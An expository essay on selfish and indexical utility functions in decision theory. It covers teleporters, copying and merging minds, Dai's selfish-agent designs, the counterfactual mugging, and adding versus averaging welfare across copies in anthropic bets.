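The second machine copies the agent, pays R to the copy, gives the original nothing, and deletes the original one step later. If a contentist refuses every time, it gets R′ at each step, which is worth R′/(1 − γ) in total. If it accepts every time, let the total be V. Half of its weight goes to the doomed original, which gets nothing, and half goes to the copy, which gets R and then faces the same choice again. So V = R/2 + γV/2, which gives V = R/(2 − γ). The contentist therefore accepts only if

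R > R′ × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ).

For the agent to use the second teleporter, R has to be more than 11 times R′ if γ is 0.9, and more than 101 times R′ if γ is 0.99. The same agent would use the first teleporter for slightly more reward than it gets at home. It requires so much more for the second only because its old body remains for one step.

This result depends heavily on how the contentist divides its concern among copies. Orseau gives equal weight to each copy made at a given step, and says that this choice is arbitrary. The doomed original gets half the weight despite having only one step to live, and the next copying halves what remains. A contentist that weighted its copies by their life expectancy would accept for a much smaller reward. An agent that values its mind instead of its body may therefore still be reluctant to travel, depending on how it weights its copies.

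Orseau also tested AIXI, a standard theoretical model of an agent that learns about its environment and maximises reward. AIXI learns to choose whichever action gives more reward. It never expects to be deleted, because any agent that still exists has survived every deletion so far and remembers only the rewards.

A learning agent that cares about one fixed slot can also get stuck in a habit. Orseau proves that if moving and staying give the same reward, and someone forces the agent to follow a particular policy for long enough, it will keep following that policy after the forcing stops. The agent can't observe its slot, so it considers only the hypotheses on which it has always been in the right one, and it expects that breaking the habit would take it out. If it was forced to teleport, for example, it will keep teleporting because it expects this to keep it in the right slot. A physically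 selfish agent that couldn't inspect its own body might make the same mistake.

### Dividing a person in two

The bodily formula can handle duplication when one of the two resulting people keeps the old body, but it fails when neither has a better physical claim to be the original.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), uses imaginary creatures called Ebborians, whose brains are flat sheets that can divide symmetrically down their thickness. Each successor gets half the old matter, and their histories are equally direct. The original body b can't be identical to both successors, since they aren't identical to each other, and nothing would make b one of them rather than the other. Psychological selfishness has the same problem, because the two minds are equally close to the original.

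Some philosophers respond with a non-branching view, on which you survive as your successor only if you have exactly one. If you have two, neither is you, and you have in effect died. Armstrong called this mildly ridiculous but noted that it gives clear preferences. Suppose that each successor's life would be worth 50. An agent that follows this view values the time after the division at 0 if both successors live, and at 50 if one dies at the moment of division. It would therefore pay someone to kill one of its successors, and would be indifferent about which one.

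It can also be unclear when a second brain comes into existence. Suppose an electronic brain has wires twice as thick as they need to be, and a technician slides a thin insulating sheet along the middle of every wire until each half forms a complete circuit that does the whole computation. The brain's thoughts don't change during the process. One brain becomes two, but there seems to be no particular moment when the second appears. If there is no definite answer halfway through about what counts as "the same physical being", the bodily formula gives no definite utility at that point either.

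The cut can also be uneven. If one half gets 90% of the thickness, it is natural to say that the old brain has lost a thin layer and that the thick half is still b. By the same reasoning, a half with 51% would inherit all of the agent's concern and the other half none, although both work equally well. An agent that cares about minds can ignore thickness, but it must choose whether to add or average utility across the halves. If it averages, slicing makes no difference as long as both halves have the same experiences. If it adds, an agent with thick circuits can easily double its utility by slicing them.

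### Merging two copies, and running on many machines

Yudkowsky also describes how two copies of a program could merge. A computer compares them bit by bit. If every bit matches, it writes out a single program; otherwise, it deletes everything. The result depends equally on both originals, because changing one bit in either would have led to deletion.

A physically selfish copy's chance of dying in a merge depends on how the merge is done. Suppose that identical copies are running on machines A and B, that the rest of each one's life would be worth 40, and that each thinks it is equally likely to be on either machine. If the technicians merge the copies by wiping B and leaving A alone, each copy should think it has a 50% chance of dying and be willing to give up as much as 20 to stop them. If they write the result to a new machine, C, and shut down A and B, the chance is 100%. If the copies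 are instead two halves of a brain separated by an insulating sheet, and the technicians merge them by pulling the sheet out, both halves are still there, joined together, and 0% looks at least as reasonable as 50%.

The merged program would have the same memories in all three cases. A physically selfish agent therefore needs to know a lot about the engineering to decide how much to fear a merger, and in the sliced-brain case even complete knowledge might not be enough. For an agent that cares about the continuation of its mind, merging identical copies is harmless in every case. But if the copies have spent a week apart, a merger that kept only A's memories would erase what B's copy remembers of that week, and Yudkowsky's strict procedure would delete both copies.

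An uploaded mind may also run on several machines, all doing the same calculation in step. Yudkowsky asks whether someone running on three processors has three times as much experience as someone running on one, and notes that a program can't detect how many processors it is running on. If we count each machine as a separate body, a physically selfish upload on three machines should treat the loss of one as a one-in-three chance of death.

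Suppose the upload runs on two machines. Every night, the operators switch off one of them at random and start a new machine in its place. Any given machine has a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten nights, but the upload remembers all ten days without a gap. If identity depends on the machine, the upload is almost certainly a different being from the one that was there at the beginning, though it feels no different.

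We could instead treat the whole installation as one body and each machine as something like a cell. Then nobody dies as long as one machine is always running. Armstrong's phrase "the physical being" fits either description, so an agent with the bodily utility function would need a rule for counting bodies. A psychologically selfish upload would still have to choose between adding and averaging across its copies, but if it averages, it can ignore the number of machines unless that number falls to zero.

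### Concern in degrees

Armstrong mentioned the possibility of giving partial credit to people who are only similar to oneself, which would lead to choices somewhere between those of his two selfish agents. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, a paper first drafted in 2014, proposes a way to calculate such credit. A mind-state is a detailed description of a brain at one moment. An agent in mind-state a gives every mind-state b a weight, w(b | a), and values its prospects at

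V(a) = Σ w(b | a) · u(b),

where u(b) is the pleasure minus the suffering in b.

Leuenberger derives the weights by assuming that a simple universal computer running a random program produces the sequence of mind-states, which makes sequences with short programs more probable. The weight w(b | a) is then roughly proportional to 2^(−K(b | a)), where K(b | a) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes b from a. Each extra bit in that program halves the concern that a should have for b.

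For the teleporter, Leuenberger compares two weights. The first is the weight that a traveller's mind-state the day before the trip gives to her mind-state the day after. The second is the weight between two of her mind-states, also two days apart, if she stays at home. Teleporting is an acceptable way to travel if the first divided by the second is close to 1, and equivalent to suicide if it is close to 0. He proposes the same test for uploads that destroy the original brain.

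Leuenberger doesn't calculate either ratio, and nobody could do so exactly, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program. His derivation also leaves out constant factors, which could matter a great deal. An error of ten bits would change a ratio by a factor of about a thousand, which is enough to make a journey count as suicide when it should count as safe, or the reverse.

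The method also depends on the physical system that runs the mind. The shortest program for a real person's mind-state first computes the physical universe and then extracts that person's mind from it. Extracting a mind from a computer chip may take a longer program than extracting one from a brain. Leuenberger shows that if the program is much longer, a human should give minds on chips almost no weight. An upload with all your memories could therefore count for very little. Other people's mind-states also get some weight, so an agent that followed the formula might not be selfish in any ordinary sense.

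### When two copies are one state

The physicist Markus Müller developed algorithmic idealism, a framework whose basic objects are "self states" rather than bodies. A self state is an abstract pattern that characterises a system at one subjective moment, and a rule of induction determines how likely each possible next state is. Sienicki (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Idealism I* that the framework treats physically distinct realisations of the same present state alike. The number of machines running a mind therefore doesn't by itself affect what that mind should expect next.

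If this is right, the two people in the tails world are in the same self state until something different happens to them. Armstrong's psychologically selfish agent wants to value only one of them, but at the basic level there is no fact about which of them it is. Running copies in parallel and merging them while they are still identical would also leave the state unchanged.

Sienicki (2025), in *Algorithmic Idealism III*, went further and tied identity to the integrity and consistency of a person's information instead of to physical continuity. In August 2026 he revised the first paper and withdrew claims this strong. He now holds that having the same information doesn't make two realisations numerically the same person, so an upload isn't automatically "you". The framework predicts which states are likely to follow the present one, but he says it doesn't assign anyone welfare or moral status.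 A physically selfish agent could therefore accept all the framework's predictions and still care only about one body.

The framework's rigorous results also don't cover some of the hardest cases. They hold for a model in which each self state is a string of bits that can only grow longer, so an agent never forgets anything. Such a model cannot represent Sleeping Beauty's amnesia drug or a merger in which two copies lose the memories that set them apart.

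## Utilities that follow the agent's perceptions or possible selves

A selfish utility function can be based on the agent's perceptions or knowledge instead of its body or mind. One based on perceptions values only what appears in the agent's own stream of experience, while one based on knowledge counts everyone the agent might still be, given what it knows. Both avoid the question of which individual the agent "really" is, but they run into difficulties when the agent learns something.

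### Three ways to build a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asked how to design a selfish agent, hoping the answer would help explain human selfishness. He found three designs.

A perception-based agent has a utility function that takes only the agent's own perceptions as input. Dai's example is AIXI, the idealised learner in Orseau's teleporter thought experiments. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its inputs, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The reward is one of its inputs, so nobody else's reward counts. One commenter thought this was all there was to human selfishness, since each of us has only one nervous system, feels only the pains in it, and so naturally cares about those most.

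A description-based agent ranks whole worlds, but its utility function contains a description detailed enough to identify one individual. The designer writes this description in at the start, and it never changes.

A narrowing agent starts out caring about everyone. Whenever it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. After it has heard its own name, noticed a scar on its left hand and eaten a particular breakfast, it cares about almost no one else.

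Exact copies cause trouble for the last two designs. After tails in the incubator case, a narrowing agent cares about both women until one of them sees something the other doesn't, such as a room number. If a description-based agent's description covers only what the woman is like, it fits both women. To single one out, the description has to mention something outside her, such as the room she is in.

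The perception-based design also differs from physical selfishness when perceptions are false. The man who wanted ducks on the pond would refuse a drug that made him imagine them, but a perception-based agent would take it. A physically selfish agent with a serious illness wants a cure, while a perception-based one would value equally an implant that made it feel healthy until it died, provided its perceptions were as good and lasted as long. The two agents have different goals unless welfare consists entirely of how life feels from the inside, in which case they may agree about the implant.

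Armstrong's body-tied utility works like the description-based design once "my body" refers to a particular body. It then ranks whole worlds by one individual's welfare, and no later observation changes the ranking. Unlike that design, it requires no description at birth, so it could apply to humans.

The narrowing design may also turn into something close to this. A commenter suggested treating "selfishness" as a goal about which the agent has incomplete information. The agent would always have wanted the best for one individual, and its observations would only tell it who that is. Until then, it would weight everyone it might be by the probability of being them, as the woman with the button did when she didn't know her room number. This isn't quite what Dai described, because his narrowing agent really values strangers at first and then stops.

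### Why two of the designs refuse to pay

Dai's main objection to the perception-based and narrowing designs comes from the counterfactual mugging, in which an agent gets $10,000 if a coin lands tails, but only if it would have paid $100 had the coin landed heads.

To see what a perception-based agent would do, one commenter replaced AIXI's endless list of programs with two environments, one for each side of the coin, each with probability 1/2. When the agent hears "heads", the probability of the tails environment drops to zero because that environment contradicts what the agent observed. In the remaining environment, paying costs the agent 100 dollars and brings it nothing, so it refuses.

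The real AIXI is harder to predict because it works with programs and input sequences, and nobody can simply tell it the rules of a thought experiment. Many programs could produce the message "the coin landed heads", and in some of them paying might lead to a reward later. Whether AIXI pays depends on how much weight it gives those programs. Another commenter, reporting an unpublished argument by Daniel Dewey, added that AIXI can't locate itself in the world. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't, so no hypothesis can contain a predictor that runs an exact copy of it. Dai's claim is therefore most likely to hold for the simplified agent.

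An agent of this kind could pay if it believed that both outcomes happen, each in its own universe, and it also valued the rewards of its copies in those universes. But the predictor can remove this reason to pay by using a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. The digit is the same in every universe, so if it comes out the wrong way, no copy receives the 10,000 dollars. Someone who didn't yet know the digit would still want to be the kind of agent that pays.

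The perception-based agent refuses to pay because it no longer believes in the tails world. The narrowing agent also refuses, but Dai gives it a variant of updateless decision theory, so the tails world keeps the same weight as the heads world, as *Another attempt to explain UDT* stresses. It refuses because, when it saw the coin land heads, it stopped caring about the person in the tails world, who hasn't seen that. His 10,000 dollars are now worth nothing to it, so paying is worth −50 dollars when judged from the start.

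A physically selfish agent pays if it uses updateless decision theory, but not if it uses causal decision theory. Its body exists whichever way the coin lands, and the body-tied formula counts that body's welfare in both worlds.

An agent is reflectively consistent if it wouldn't want to replace its own values or decision procedure. The two agents that refuse to pay fail this test because, before the toss, each would expect to gain 4,950 dollars by rewriting itself into an agent that pays.

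One commenter doubted that the counterfactual mugging has a right answer, and refusing leaves the agent 100 dollars richer in the actual world. The case also doesn't show that selfishness is the problem, because an agent that wants only paperclips, and could spend the money on them, would also refuse if it updated on the coin in the ordinary way. For the perception-based agent, the mugging is therefore mostly an objection to updating. It is a more direct objection to the narrowing agent, which would pay under its decision theory if its values had not changed. In Dai's second objection, which needs no predictor, one copy chooses between a small pleasure for itself and a larger one for the other copy.

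### Freezing selfish values or rewinding them

If an agent finds that its values shift in a way it would have given something up to prevent, it has to decide which values to keep. Dai notes that an artificial agent would make this decision using its current values. A narrowing agent would therefore turn itself into a description-based agent that permanently keeps the values it held at that moment.

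However, a human who discovered that she had lost her concern for others merely because they had seen different things than she had might think this was a mistake she ought to undo. She would then restore her values to what they were before the change. If she restores the values she had before her very first observation, she is no longer selfish.

Suppose a narrowing agent began by caring equally about eight people, itself included. Its first observation cut the group to four, the second to two, and the third left only the agent. It can now give up 3 units of its own welfare to give each of the other seven 1 unit.

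- With its present values frozen, the offer is worth −3.
- If it undoes one observation, it cares about one other person, and the offer is worth −3 + 1 = −2.
- If it undoes two, it cares about three others, and the offer is worth −3 + 3 = 0.
- If it undoes all three, it cares about all seven, and the offer is worth −3 + 7 = 4.

The design doesn't specify how far back to go, although the obvious stopping point is the beginning, since an agent that regards the third change as a mistake has the same reason to regret the first. Freezing is also arbitrary, because how selfish the agent ends up depends on when it learns to rewrite itself. If it had learned to do so after its first observation, it would have permanently kept its concern for four people.

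The agent's present values favour freezing, but this is weak evidence that they are the right values, because almost any values favour their own preservation. Its original values favour rewinding for the same reason. Dai also mentioned a third possibility, which is to keep the inconsistent decision theory because one prefers a way of deciding that isn't too alien. He drew no conclusion, but he thought it plausible that humans are selfish because we are perception-based or narrowing agents, or because we once were and have since turned ourselves into something like description-based agents.

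Body-tied selfishness mostly avoids this dilemma. A physically selfish agent never had a wider concern to go back to, and learning which body it has changes only its estimates. If people work this way, Dai's choice between freezing and rewinding doesn't arise in ordinary life. It may arise when someone is about to be copied, because "my body" can then refer to the new body.

Twelve years later, Dai still counted the problem as unsolved. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he put it first in a list of open problems: "Indexical values are not reflectively consistent." He wrote that UDT (updateless decision theory) avoids the problem only by assuming it away, because its utility function takes whole histories of the world and has no place for "I". Such a function can still favour one copy over another, but it can't change which copy it favours when the agent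 finds out where it is. Humans seem to have indexical values, and Dai didn't know what they should do about the problem.

A commenter working on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents that model themselves as part of the physical world, replied that the theory allows agents that care only about their own observations. But if several copies of such an agent exist together, each values the others as much as itself, so the agents aren't purely indexical. The commenter approved of this result, arguing that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies. The commenter compared failing to do so to planning on Monday to diet on Tuesday and then eating cake. In both cases, versions of one agent disagree, and a rational agent should be able to settle the disagreement by negotiating with itself.

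The comparison with dieting is helpful, but it assumes that the earlier self's preferences should count. A dieter usually agrees the next day that eating the cake was a mistake, whereas a selfish copy that takes everything for itself may not regret it. If that copy never shared the original's concern for the other copy, it is hard to say what it has got wrong. The commenter also admitted that the theory has a more serious problem. One way to reconcile it with human values would be to accept that experiences worse than death don't matter and that, among several copies of you, only the best-off one counts. The commenter disliked that solution, and Dai still considered most of the problems on his list far from solved.

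### Adding or averaging over possible selves

In a 2014 exchange with Armstrong, lackofcheese proposed a utility function that also depends on what the agent knows. The agent's possible selves are the individuals it could be, given its evidence. When a world contains several possible selves, the agent can add up their welfare or take the average. Once it learns which one it is, it has only one possible self in that world and cares only about that one.

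The choice between adding and averaging changes the highest price, x, that an agent will pay for the incubator's coupon. For an agent that adds, buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so it pays up to 2/3. For an agent that averages, the factor of 2 disappears, and buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

so it pays up to 1/2.

Both rules differ from copy-altruism. Under lackofcheese's proposal, a woman who sees a "2" on her door knows that she isn't the woman in Room 1 and stops caring about her, while a copy-altruist would still care. Armstrong pointed out that this difference doesn't affect behavior while the agent doesn't know who she is, because updateless decision theory makes selfish agents in that position act like copy-altruists.

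Armstrong argues for averaging with the example of an uploaded mind that is about to eat a chocolate bar and then stub its toe. The upload runs on one or more computers in perfect step, and the number of computers may change from one moment to the next. Suppose the chocolate is worth 2 and the toe −3. If ten computers run during the chocolate and one during the toe, an agent that adds utility across copies gets 20 − 3 = 17, while on a single computer throughout it would get −1. It should therefore pay for extra computers while it eats the chocolate, although it will never notice them. An agent that averages across copies gets −1 either way, so it has no reason to pay.

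Averaging looks sensible here, but lackofcheese thought the example assumed that the number of copies doesn't matter. If the copies could be told apart, lackofcheese would pay for more of them during the chocolate. Indistinguishable copies seemed a harder case, and lackofcheese had already found a problem with averaging over possible selves.

### Jack and Roger

Suppose the two people in the tails world are called Jack and Roger. After heads, the incubator creates only one of them, and each is equally likely. So both exist with probability 1/2, only Jack with probability 1/4, and only Roger with probability 1/4. They wake without knowing their names.

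An agent that averages over its possible selves pays up to 1/2 at this stage, exactly as before. Now it learns that it is Jack. In the world with both men, Jack is its only remaining possible self. The world with only Roger contains no possible self at all, so it drops out of the calculation. Buying the coupon is worth

½ × (1 − x) + ¼ × (−x) = ½ − ¾x,

and the agent pays up to 2/3. If it learns that it is Roger, the same sum gives the same answer. It knew all along that it was one or the other, so it could have foreseen that its price would rise to 2/3 whatever it heard.

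A trader can exploit this. Suppose everyone starts with a coupon. Before the names are revealed, the agent thinks its coupon is worth £0.50 and will gladly sell it for £0.55. Afterwards, it thinks the coupon is worth about £0.67 and will gladly buy it back for £0.65. It ends up with the same coupon and £0.10 less, whichever way the coin landed. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and lackofcheese thought the agent was vulnerable to one because it failed to take in new evidence properly.

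An agent that foresaw both trades could refuse them as a package. With updateless decision theory, it could also fix its price at 1/2 in advance and stick to it. But lackofcheese found it absurd that Jack would then turn down a coupon at £0.55 that he now thinks is a bargain. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that gives up money in one world gains in the other. Jack's refusal brings no such gain, because he would have wanted the coupon just as much if he had turned out to be Roger.

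Only the agent that averages over its possible selves has the problem of changing its price when it learns its name. An agent that adds instead of averaging pays up to 2/3 both before and after. So does a physically selfish agent, because at both stages it ignores the world where its body doesn't exist. A psychologically selfish agent with updateless decision theory pays 1/2 at both stages, because Jack counts a loss to Roger as his own in the world where only Roger exists.

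Armstrong first answered that linked decisions made the paradox go away. After lackofcheese spelled out the three probabilities, Armstrong gave a better reply. He said the averaging rule isn't a utility function over worlds, because it mixes up how much a world is worth with how likely the agent is to be in it.

The heads worlds illustrate his point. If the agent buys, the one person who exists after heads loses x. To Jack, the world with only Jack is worth −x and the world with only Roger is worth 0, so an even chance of the two should be worth −x/2. But before it learns its name, the averaging agent values that even chance at −x. No fixed values for the two worlds can give both results. If we value the even chance at −x/2 throughout, the agent pays 2/3 at both stages, like a physically selfish one. If we value both worlds at −x throughout, it pays 1/2 at both stages, like a psychologically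 selfish one.

Armstrong's diagnosis is right, but it doesn't justify averaging over possible selves. That rule was supposed to be one reasonable way to be selfish, and he has shown that it isn't a coherent set of preferences over worlds, which is close to what lackofcheese wanted to prove. The objection does have limits, as lackofcheese acknowledged. It doesn't apply to everyone who pays 1/2 for the coupon, or to averaging in general. A copy-altruist who averages over all the copies in a world, whether or not she might be them, pays 1/2 before and after. The problem arises when the set of people being averaged over shrinks as the agent learns more.

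### A film that both copies enjoy

Armstrong thought that a similar case would be a problem for an agent that adds. In this case, the coupon is replaced with something that benefits both people at once, such as a film they can both enjoy. An agent that adds counts the pleasure twice before they find out who they are, but only once afterwards.

He didn't work out an example, and lackofcheese wasn't convinced that there was a paradox. The two decisions are linked, so if Jack hadn't put the film on for Roger, Roger wouldn't have put it on for Jack. Each therefore has a selfish reason to do it. If only one of them gets to choose, receiving the offer distinguishes him from the other, so nothing is counted twice.

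For a purely selfish agent, lackofcheese seems to be right. Suppose both men exist and know it. The film is worth 3 to each of them, and each would have to pay 4 to see it. Before they learn their names, an agent that adds up both men's utilities values seeing the film at 6 − 8 = −2. After they learn their names, it values seeing the film at 3 − 4 = −1. The agent refuses both times, because when it counts the benefit twice, it also counts the cost twice.

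The case is more damaging if the agent also cares about somebody who isn't a copy. Suppose Jack and Roger can either watch the film or have the machine make a single gift worth 4 to a friend, whose welfare they value as much as their own. They must choose the same option before learning their names, and may revise the choice afterwards. Before learning its name, an agent that adds compares 3 + 3 = 6 with 4 and picks the film. When it learns its name, whichever it is, it compares 3 with 4 and switches to the gift. Like the averaging agent with its coupon, it could have predicted how it would change its mind, and someone could charge it for each change.

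Almost everyone cares at least a little about some friend, so this is a weakness in adding over possible selves. A physically selfish agent who also cares about the friend picks the gift both times, because he counts only one body's welfare from the start. A copy-altruist who adds up the copies' welfare picks the film both times, because learning that he is Jack gives him no reason to stop caring about Roger.

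## Utilities that do not mention who the agent is

Jack changed his mind about the coupon because learning his name changed what he cared about. An agent can avoid this by ranking whole worlds without using the word "I".

Armstrong describes three agents of this kind. The first is devoted to a single cause, such as making paperclips, enhancing shareholder value or awaiting the Messiah, and gives her own life and pleasure no weight compared with it. The second is a total utilitarian, who wants to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, including her own. The third is an average utilitarian, who wants to maximize that sum divided by the number of people.

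The first two agents value money for different reasons. If both women in the tails world win £1, a cause-devoted agent sees £2 more for the cause, while a total utilitarian sees two people who are each a pound better off. This difference doesn't affect how they bet on the coin. But if each woman would enjoy a chocolate bar more than a pound, the total utilitarian would hand out chocolate, while the cause-devoted agent would keep the money.

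The two utilitarians also have copy-altruistic versions, which count only the welfare of the agent's copies. A copy-altruist can be as selfish as anyone towards outsiders. In Armstrong's example, she would rather have a chocolate bar than let Cinderella have it, but doesn't mind if her copy gets it instead.

A preference for a cause is not necessarily identity-free. Each of the two nationalists, for example, identifies the cause as "my country".

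### The swap test

In the comments under Beluga's *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014), lackofcheese set out a notation that makes it easy to check whether a utility depends on which cell is the agent's. There are two cells, B and C. Let $B and $C be the amounts of money in them, and let o(B) be 1 if cell B is occupied and 0 if it is empty, with o(C) defined the same way. We write the utility of an agent whose cell is B, then swap B and C in the formula. If its value stays the same in every world, the utility doesn't depend on which cell is the agent's.

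| What the agent wants | Utility | After the swap | Unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most money in total | $B + $C | $C + $B | Yes |
| The highest average | ($B + $C) / (o(B) + o(C)) | ($C + $B) / (o(C) + o(B)) | Yes |
| The most for itself | $B | $C | No |
| More for itself and less for the other | $B − $C | $C − $B | No |
| The most in total, but only if it exists | o(B) × ($B + $C) | o(C) × ($C + $B) | No |

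Suppose that both cells have someone in them, and that B contains 10 dollars and C nothing. The total is 10 and the average is 5, and both stay the same if the money changes cells. The selfish agent's utility falls from 10 to 0. (The average has no value if both cells are empty, since it would then be zero divided by zero. Beluga suggested setting it to 0 in that case.)

The selfish utility is an even mixture of the first and fourth rows:

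$B = ½($B + $C) + ½($B − $C).

The swap does not change the first half but reverses the sign of the second. Selfish copies therefore agree on increasing their joint wealth but disagree on how to divide it.

The rule F takes a body and returns a utility function. A utility passes the test if F returns the same function for both bodies. A copy-altruist's utility passes even though it mentions "my copies", because that phrase refers to the same group whichever copy uses it. It would fail if we swapped her with Cinderella instead of with a copy.

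If a rule passes the test, copies that follow it are guaranteed to share a goal, but agents with different rules can also share a goal, as the nurse and her patient did.

### Why the agent's location drops out

Recall the button that gives 10 units of welfare to the woman in Room 1 and takes 3 from the woman in Room 2. A selfish woman's choice depends on p, her probability of being in Room 1. For a total utilitarian, pressing is worth 10 − 3 = 7 in either room, so her expected gain is

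7p + 7(1 − p) = 7,

whatever p is. She should press even if she sees a "2" on her door. An average utilitarian who counts only the two women gets 3.5. The selfish woman reached the same figure by giving herself even odds of being in each room, but the average utilitarian doesn't need any odds.

Updateless decision theory suits agents like this. All the copies assign the same utility to every possible world, and their decisions are linked, so lackofcheese could treat the coupon as a single decision and only had to find the best price given the coin's ordinary probabilities. *Another attempt to explain UDT* advises acting as if there were no fact about which copy you are until you find out: "You're all your copies at once." Identity-free agents can follow this advice without giving up anything they want, since all the copies want the same things.

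In the incubator case, nobody exists beforehand to choose a policy, so Beluga imagined that the part of the incubator that makes people is benevolent and can program a maximum price into them. This part would choose 2/3 if the people were total utilitarians and 1/2 if they were average utilitarians, as updateless decision theory recommends. But it couldn't adopt selfish people's goals, because those goals conflict.

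Armstrong gets the same prices by assuming that the right choice doesn't depend on how the decision problem came about. People in the incubator should then choose as they would if an earlier woman had existed, made a plan and then been copied. To defend the assumption, he imagines someone who has forgotten everything before Monday but kept her preferences and her knowledge of the problem. He thinks she shouldn't pay to get her memories back before choosing, because nothing in them would be relevant to the choice.

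### Caring about everyone, but only if one exists

The agent in the last row of the table looks like an ordinary altruist. It wants people to have as much money as possible in total, but is indifferent to worlds where it doesn't exist. Armstrong at first saw no difference between this agent and a total utilitarian, since the two agree about every world the agent could find itself in.

The coupon shows the difference. Suppose that after heads the only person is equally likely to be in either cell. For an agent whose cell is B, buying at price x is worth

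¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.25x,

so it pays up to 4/5, while a true total utilitarian pays up to 2/3. The first term is 0 because the agent ignores the loss when the only person is in cell C. At a price of 0.75, the agent expects to gain 0.0625 by its own measure, but the people the incubator creates lose 0.125 between them on average. The same restriction raises an average utilitarian's price from 1/2 to 2/3.

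An altruist therefore passes the test only if she cares about worlds she is not in. Identity-free utilities rank a world without the agent in the same way as any other, so they don't need an arbitrary constant C for those worlds or a rule for finding the person most like the agent.

### Who belongs in the average?

Suppose that n other people exist, whichever way the coin falls, and that an average utilitarian cares about them too. They don't buy coupons, and the bet doesn't affect them. After tails there are 2 + n people, two of whom gain 1 − x, so buying raises the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + n). After heads there are 1 + n people and one of them loses x, so the average falls by x/(1 + n). The two sides of the coin are equally likely, so the agent breaks even when

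2(1 − x)/(2 + n) = x/(1 + n),

which gives

x = (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n).

The highest price is 1/2 when n is 0, about 0.57 when n is 1, about 0.65 when n is 10, and close to 2/3 when n is very large. When n is 0, a pound after tails adds only half as much to the average as a pound after heads, which cancels the gain from the second purchase. In a large population, one extra person hardly changes the size of the group, so the average utilitarian bets almost like a total utilitarian.

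It is odd that hearing about ten strangers on an island should raise someone's price from 50p to 65p. The self-sampling assumption has the same problem with its reference class. If the class includes the n strangers, a person who finds herself in one of the incubator's rooms should give being there a probability of 2/(2 + n) after tails and 1/(1 + n) after heads. Her probability for tails is then (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n), which exactly matches her price for this bet. Armstrong calls the two difficulties closely analogous.

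A copy-altruist who averages welfare can ignore the strangers, so her price stays at 1/2 however many there are. But she needs to know who counts as a copy. If someone on the island is exactly like her except for one childhood memory, her price is 1/2 or about 0.57, depending on whether that person counts. Adding up welfare instead avoids this problem in the coupon case, because people unaffected by the bet add the same amount to the total whether or not she buys.

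### Replacement and sacrifice

Identity-free agents do not mind which of two equally well-off people exists. After heads, both the total and the average utilitarian give the world the same utility whether it contains Sleeping Beauty or Snow White. A total utilitarian Sleeping Beauty would therefore let a machine destroy her painlessly and build Snow White in her place, if Snow White's life would be as good as the rest of Sleeping Beauty's and nobody else was worse off. She would prefer the exchange if Snow White's life would be slightly better. A copy-altruist would accept only a copy as the replacement, a full altruist would accept a stranger, and a cause-devoted agent would accept anyone who served the cause equally well.

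An average utilitarian's answer depends on how she takes the average. Suppose that her life so far has been worth 30 and the rest would be worth 40. If she averages over everyone who ever lives, staying alive gives one life worth 70, while replacement gives two lives worth 30 and 40, an average of 35, so she should refuse. If she averages over the people alive at each moment, replacement makes no difference.

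Charlie Steiner, who used to comment on LessWrong as Manfred, noted that an average utilitarian would feed one of her copies to alligators if this made the others well enough off. A selfish agent who averaged over the copies she might turn out to be would dislike the plan, because she might be the copy that gets eaten.

The two kinds of averaging can lead to different decisions. Suppose three copies each have a life worth 10. If one is fed to the alligators, her life is worth 0 and the other two lives are worth 14 each. An average utilitarian who counts only the survivors accepts this, because the average rises from 10 to 14. A selfish copy with a one-in-three chance of being the victim refuses, because her expected value is (0 + 14 + 14)/3, or about 9.3. A copy-altruist who adds up welfare also refuses, because the total falls from 30 to 28.

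If the survivors' lives would be worth 16 instead, the total rises to 32 and the selfish copy's expectation rises to about 10.7. The selfish copy and the copy-altruist now both accept the plan before anyone knows who the victim will be. Once the lot is drawn, a selfish victim will want to escape, while a copy-altruist will still think the plan is good and go willingly. Few people would call her choice self-interest, though they might admire it.

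### Translating selfishness into a ranking of worlds

A utility function that ranks worlds can perhaps still be selfish. A commenter under *Where do selfish values come from?* suggested that concern for one particular individual, including that individual's counterfactual versions, could be expressed as a utility function over worlds, which an updateless agent could use like any other. The selfish row of the table does this for the person in cell B. Her utility is $B, and someone outside both cells could calculate it.

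Arguing against his own view, Beluga had an egoist object to this translation. The egoist cares about the money in cell B only if the person there is him. If the coin had fallen the other way, somebody else might have been in the cell, and the egoist has no more connection to that person than to the person in cell C. He and that person share no past self, unlike two possible futures of one man. The egoist concludes that he should bet like an average utilitarian and pay no more than 50 cents.

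In reply, lackofcheese said that the egoist still doesn't know how the coin fell, so he has to decide how much to care about each of the people he could actually be. If he knows he is in cell B, he is there whichever way the coin fell, and $B is the only utility that makes sense. This is a good answer for someone who knows his cell, but someone who doesn't is left with adding or averaging over his possible selves.

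Steiner agreed that one could "pre-chew" selfish preferences into a utility over worlds, but doubted that this was the last word. He argued that an agent with such preferences will sometimes need self-locating probabilities to do the translation. The woman with the button is a case of this. Before she sees her room number, the translation of "my welfare" that matches her selfish choice is

p × (welfare in Room 1) + (1 − p) × (welfare in Room 2),

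and p is her probability of being in Room 1. Without p, she can't write down the function that was supposed to save her from asking where she is. The coupon doesn't reveal this problem, because after tails both women gain the same amount and any value of p gives the same answer.

Steiner's own example uses brains whose circuits can be sliced into thinner ones. One agent is selfish and thinks her chance of being a given brain is proportional to its thickness. Another has no beliefs about which brain she is, but weights each brain's payoff by its thickness. They make the same bets, so the second agent's values are a translation of the first's. But making this translation requires taking the weights from the first agent's probabilities.

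Treating the weights as part of the agent's values, instead of deriving them from probabilities, can make the agent unselfish. If the woman with the button permanently gives each room a weight of one half, she has the utility function of a copy-altruist who averages. When she sees a "2" on her door, pressing is still worth 3.5 by her own measure, so she presses and loses 3 units of welfare, whereas a selfish woman would not press.

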